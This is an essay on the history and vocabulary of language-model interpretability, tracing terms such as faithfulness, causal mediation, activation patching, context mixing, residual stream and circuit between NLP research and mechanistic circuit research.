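Circuit research probably took up the idea of contrastive explanation without the name. Wang's team used the logit difference between two names in the same year that Yin and Neubig published their method, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* points out the similarity. However, *MIB* bases its choice of the logit difference on a 2024 study of patching by Fred Zhang and Nanda, so any influence from Yin and Neubig is not obvious.

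The word "counterfactual" is somewhat confusing because the primer uses it both for an explanation of why a model chose one word over another and for the second set of prompts in a patching experiment. A method can use either kind of contrast without the other. ALTI-Logit can compare two words on a single prompt, while ACDC compares two prompts using the whole output distribution.

By 2019, researchers were describing attention heads by their function. Clark's group found heads in BERT whose attention followed grammatical relations, much like those in Voita's pruning study. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the later work on induction heads with going further, because it explained how a pair of heads works together.

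A component's functional name can depend on the task researchers happened to study. One head in GPT-2 small is called both a "negative name mover" and a "copy suppression" head, and a reader who doesn't know this could easily count two mechanisms.

### What makes an explanation faithful?

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may trust the prediction for reasons that played no part in it.

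They advise against testing faithfulness with human judgments or human-provided correct answers, since both reflect what people think the model should do. By this standard, the grammar tests of ALTI-Logit measured plausibility, because a rule of English determined the right word. These tests also provide some evidence about faithfulness when a model almost always answers correctly. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi's team kept to the distinction by testing faithfulness separately from agreement with the decisive word.

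Tests of circuits closely resemble tests that Jacovi and Goldberg had already described. If an explanation can itself make predictions, researchers can measure how well it imitates the model, a property the earlier literature called "fidelity". Another test, "sufficiency", keeps only the input words that an explanation ranks highest. Researchers apply the same idea to model components when they replace everything outside a circuit.

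The term "faithfulness" is older than its use in NLP. Jacovi and Goldberg trace "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper by Harrington and colleagues, and mention "accountability", "transparency" and "descriptive accuracy" among the other names for it or for closely related ideas. They also wanted researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies the model and will therefore be wrong for some inputs. Circuit researchers do report degrees of faithfulness, but *MIB* cites earlier circuit papers for its measure, so it's unclear how much Jacovi and Goldberg influenced the practice.

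*MIB* reports that circuit researchers were using "faithfulness" for two different goals, which "overloads the term". Some wanted to know whether a circuit helps the model do the task well, and others whether it behaves like the full model. The benchmark measures the first with the circuit performance ratio and the second with the circuit-model distance.

Only the distance matches what Jacovi and Goldberg meant by faithfulness. For example, leaving out the negative name movers can improve the performance ratio but makes the circuit a worse description of GPT-2 small.

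### A nurse, a man and an aspirin

Vig and colleagues took their method from statistics, where researchers use it to separate the ways a treatment affects an outcome. In an example from Judea Pearl, a drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which statisticians call the mediator. Vig's team treated individual neurons and attention heads as mediators.

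After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the relative change in this ratio:

$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

To measure the indirect effect through one head, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave the head the activation it has when the sentence contains "man". If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, for example, the indirect effect would be 1. For the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the head at its "nurse" activation.

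Mediation analysis needs fewer assumptions in language models than in medicine. A doctor can't observe the same patient with and without a drug at the same time, but researchers can run a model on both versions of a sentence, with any combination of activations. Vig's team found that relatively few components carried much of the gender bias. Circuit researchers later looked for the same kind of concentration.

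### Five names for patching

The experiment for the indirect effect is activation patching. The primer treats "causal mediation analysis", "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" as other names for it, which is useful for readers who come across the same experiment in different papers. But the names differ in emphasis:

| Name | Associated with | What it emphasizes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis | Vig and colleagues, 2020 | Separating direct from indirect effects |
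| Interchange intervention | Geiger and colleagues, 2020 | Taking the new activation from another input |
| Causal tracing | Meng and colleagues, 2022 | Adding noise to the input, then restoring original activations |
| Resampling ablation | Chan and colleagues, 2022 | Taking the new activation from another input |
| Activation patching | Circuit research generally | Replacing an activation, from whatever source |

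*MIB* treats "interchange intervention" as a narrower term than "activation patching", which also covers replacing an activation with zeros, an average or noise. A reader told that a head matters "under activation patching" therefore still needs to know what replaced the activation.

The primer treats "intervention" as a better term than "ablation", because researchers usually replace an activation instead of removing it. The correction is sensible, but the primer doesn't follow it throughout, and other papers still use the older word. *MIB* refers to "mean ablations", and Arad and colleagues describe the competition's tests as "counterfactual ablations".

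Patching also became better known than its origins. In a popular 2022 guide to the field, Nanda credited it to Meng's team, although Vig's and Geiger's groups had both applied it to neural networks in 2020. He considered patching mechanistic, but he did not consider the study by Meng's team mechanistic, even though it used patching to decide where to edit a model.

### Mixing and flow

Kobayashi and colleagues used "mixing" as the opposite of "preserving" what a token already had. The two words make it easy to say that a block can attend widely and still change a token very little. Researchers can also compare models by their mixing ratio, which averaged 37% in a tiny version of BERT and 15% in the largest one, presumably because a model with few layers has to do more in each.

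Brunner's team had used gradients to study the same mixing process. From the third layer of BERT on, other tokens often contributed more to a vector than the token at that position did, but one could often still identify that token from the vector.

Speech researchers soon adopted the vocabulary. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) applied Value Zeroing and the norms of Kobayashi's group to speech models. The primer then used "context mixing" as the heading for these methods and ALTI, and described information flow routes as a "patch-free context mixing approach".

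Context mixing and patching overlap. The primer correctly describes Value Zeroing as a way to measure context mixing, as a form of input attribution that alters the model's computation, and as an intervention that sets activations to zero. Mohebbi's team ran the experiment to answer a question about tokens, while a circuit researcher would probably have called it zero ablation of value vectors.

"Information flow" is even less precise. Vig's team used it to mean how an input's effects reach the output through the model's components. Mohebbi's team used it for both the path from the input vectors to the output and the pattern of attention weights. In this last sense, Value Zeroing leaves the "information flow" unchanged even when it stops a token from contributing anything.

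The phrase doesn't determine how to calculate a flow either. Besides rollout, Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention flow, which treats each share as the capacity of a pipe and finds the most that could pass from a word to the output. In the two-token model from the discussion of rollout, the direct path can carry 0.3 from the first token and the other path 0.4, so attention flow gives 0.7, while rollout gives 0.58. Ferrando and Voita's method would keep or drop each connection without calculating a total.

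### Residual streams and circuits

The words that researchers in Barcelona and Groningen took from circuit research are easier to trace, because the primer gives sources for them. It cites a 2021 report by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic for "residual stream" and the Circuits thread for "circuit".

NLP papers had usually used the term "residual connection" for the addition of a block's input to its output. The newer term, "residual stream", describes one vector that each block in the model updates, which makes it natural to ask whether a head in layer 9 uses the output of a head in layer 2. Ferrando and Voita needed this view to treat the vector's successive states as nodes in a graph.

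The primer also adopts Elhage's names for a head's two matrices, calling $W_{QK}$ the "query-key circuit" and $W_{OV}$ the "output-value circuit". It credits both Elhage's and Kobayashi's groups for the sum that goes with them, and *Contribution Weights* (2026) also cites both. The two communities had arrived at much the same mathematics, and the NLP researchers adopted the names used in mechanistic interpretability.

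This left "circuit" with two meanings. It can mean a matrix within a single attention head, such as the output-value circuit that every head has, or a group of heads and the connections between them, such as the Mary-and-John circuit with its 26 heads. A head can therefore have circuits of its own without belonging to the circuit for any known task.

### How much did NLP contribute?

On a generous reading, NLP researchers supplied the tests and distinctions that circuit research needed. They had learned from probing that a model may contain information it doesn't use, and from the dispute over attention weights that a plausible explanation may be unfaithful. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that mechanistic researchers later faced the same issues with sparse autoencoders, and that some proposed the same remedy of checking results by intervening on the model.

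A less generous reading is that NLP researchers mostly passed on or renamed other people's ideas. Mediation came from statistics, saliency from computer vision, and "faithfulness" from a decades-old literature. NLP researchers then adopted "residual stream" and "circuit", so they seem to have been better at adopting terms than at supplying them.

The second reading is right about where most of the words came from, but it undervalues the work of applying them. Statistics offered no rule for what counts as a mediator inside a transformer, and Vig's team worked that out for neurons and attention heads two years before the Mary-and-John circuit appeared. This work is the strongest case that NLP shaped circuit research. The case for contrastive explanation is much weaker, because circuit researchers were already using logit differences, apparently without needing the term.

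### Why "context mixing" stayed local

Recent papers show which terms spread and which didn't. In 2025, *MIB* and the BlackboxNLP competition based their scores on faithfulness, and both rely on activation patching. *MIB* also describes an edge as reflecting "information flow" between two components. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) cites Pearl's work on direct and indirect effects and the context-mixing paper by Mohebbi's team.

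Papers from 2026 often describe context mixing using other terms. *Contribution Weights* measures how much each token adds to an attention block's output, and describes attention as governing "information mixing". *LIG* calculates how much each token's vector contributes to every other token's vector in the next layer, and calls this "flow analysis". *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* builds similar matrices for attention and feed-forward blocks under the heading "information flow".

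Research on context mixing has spread further than the term. *RIFT* (2026), whose full title refers to "token influence", cites ALTI and the information flow routes along with ACDC. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) cites the paper by Mohebbi's team alongside the Mary-and-John circuit and Anthropic's work on attention. A handful of papers can't show how common the term is across the field, but these suggest that circuit researchers can find and use the work without adopting its central term. One likely reason is that "information flow" sounds familiar and can also describe feed-forward blocks and whole circuits. "Context mixing" applies only to what passes between tokens, which makes it more precise but less widely useful.
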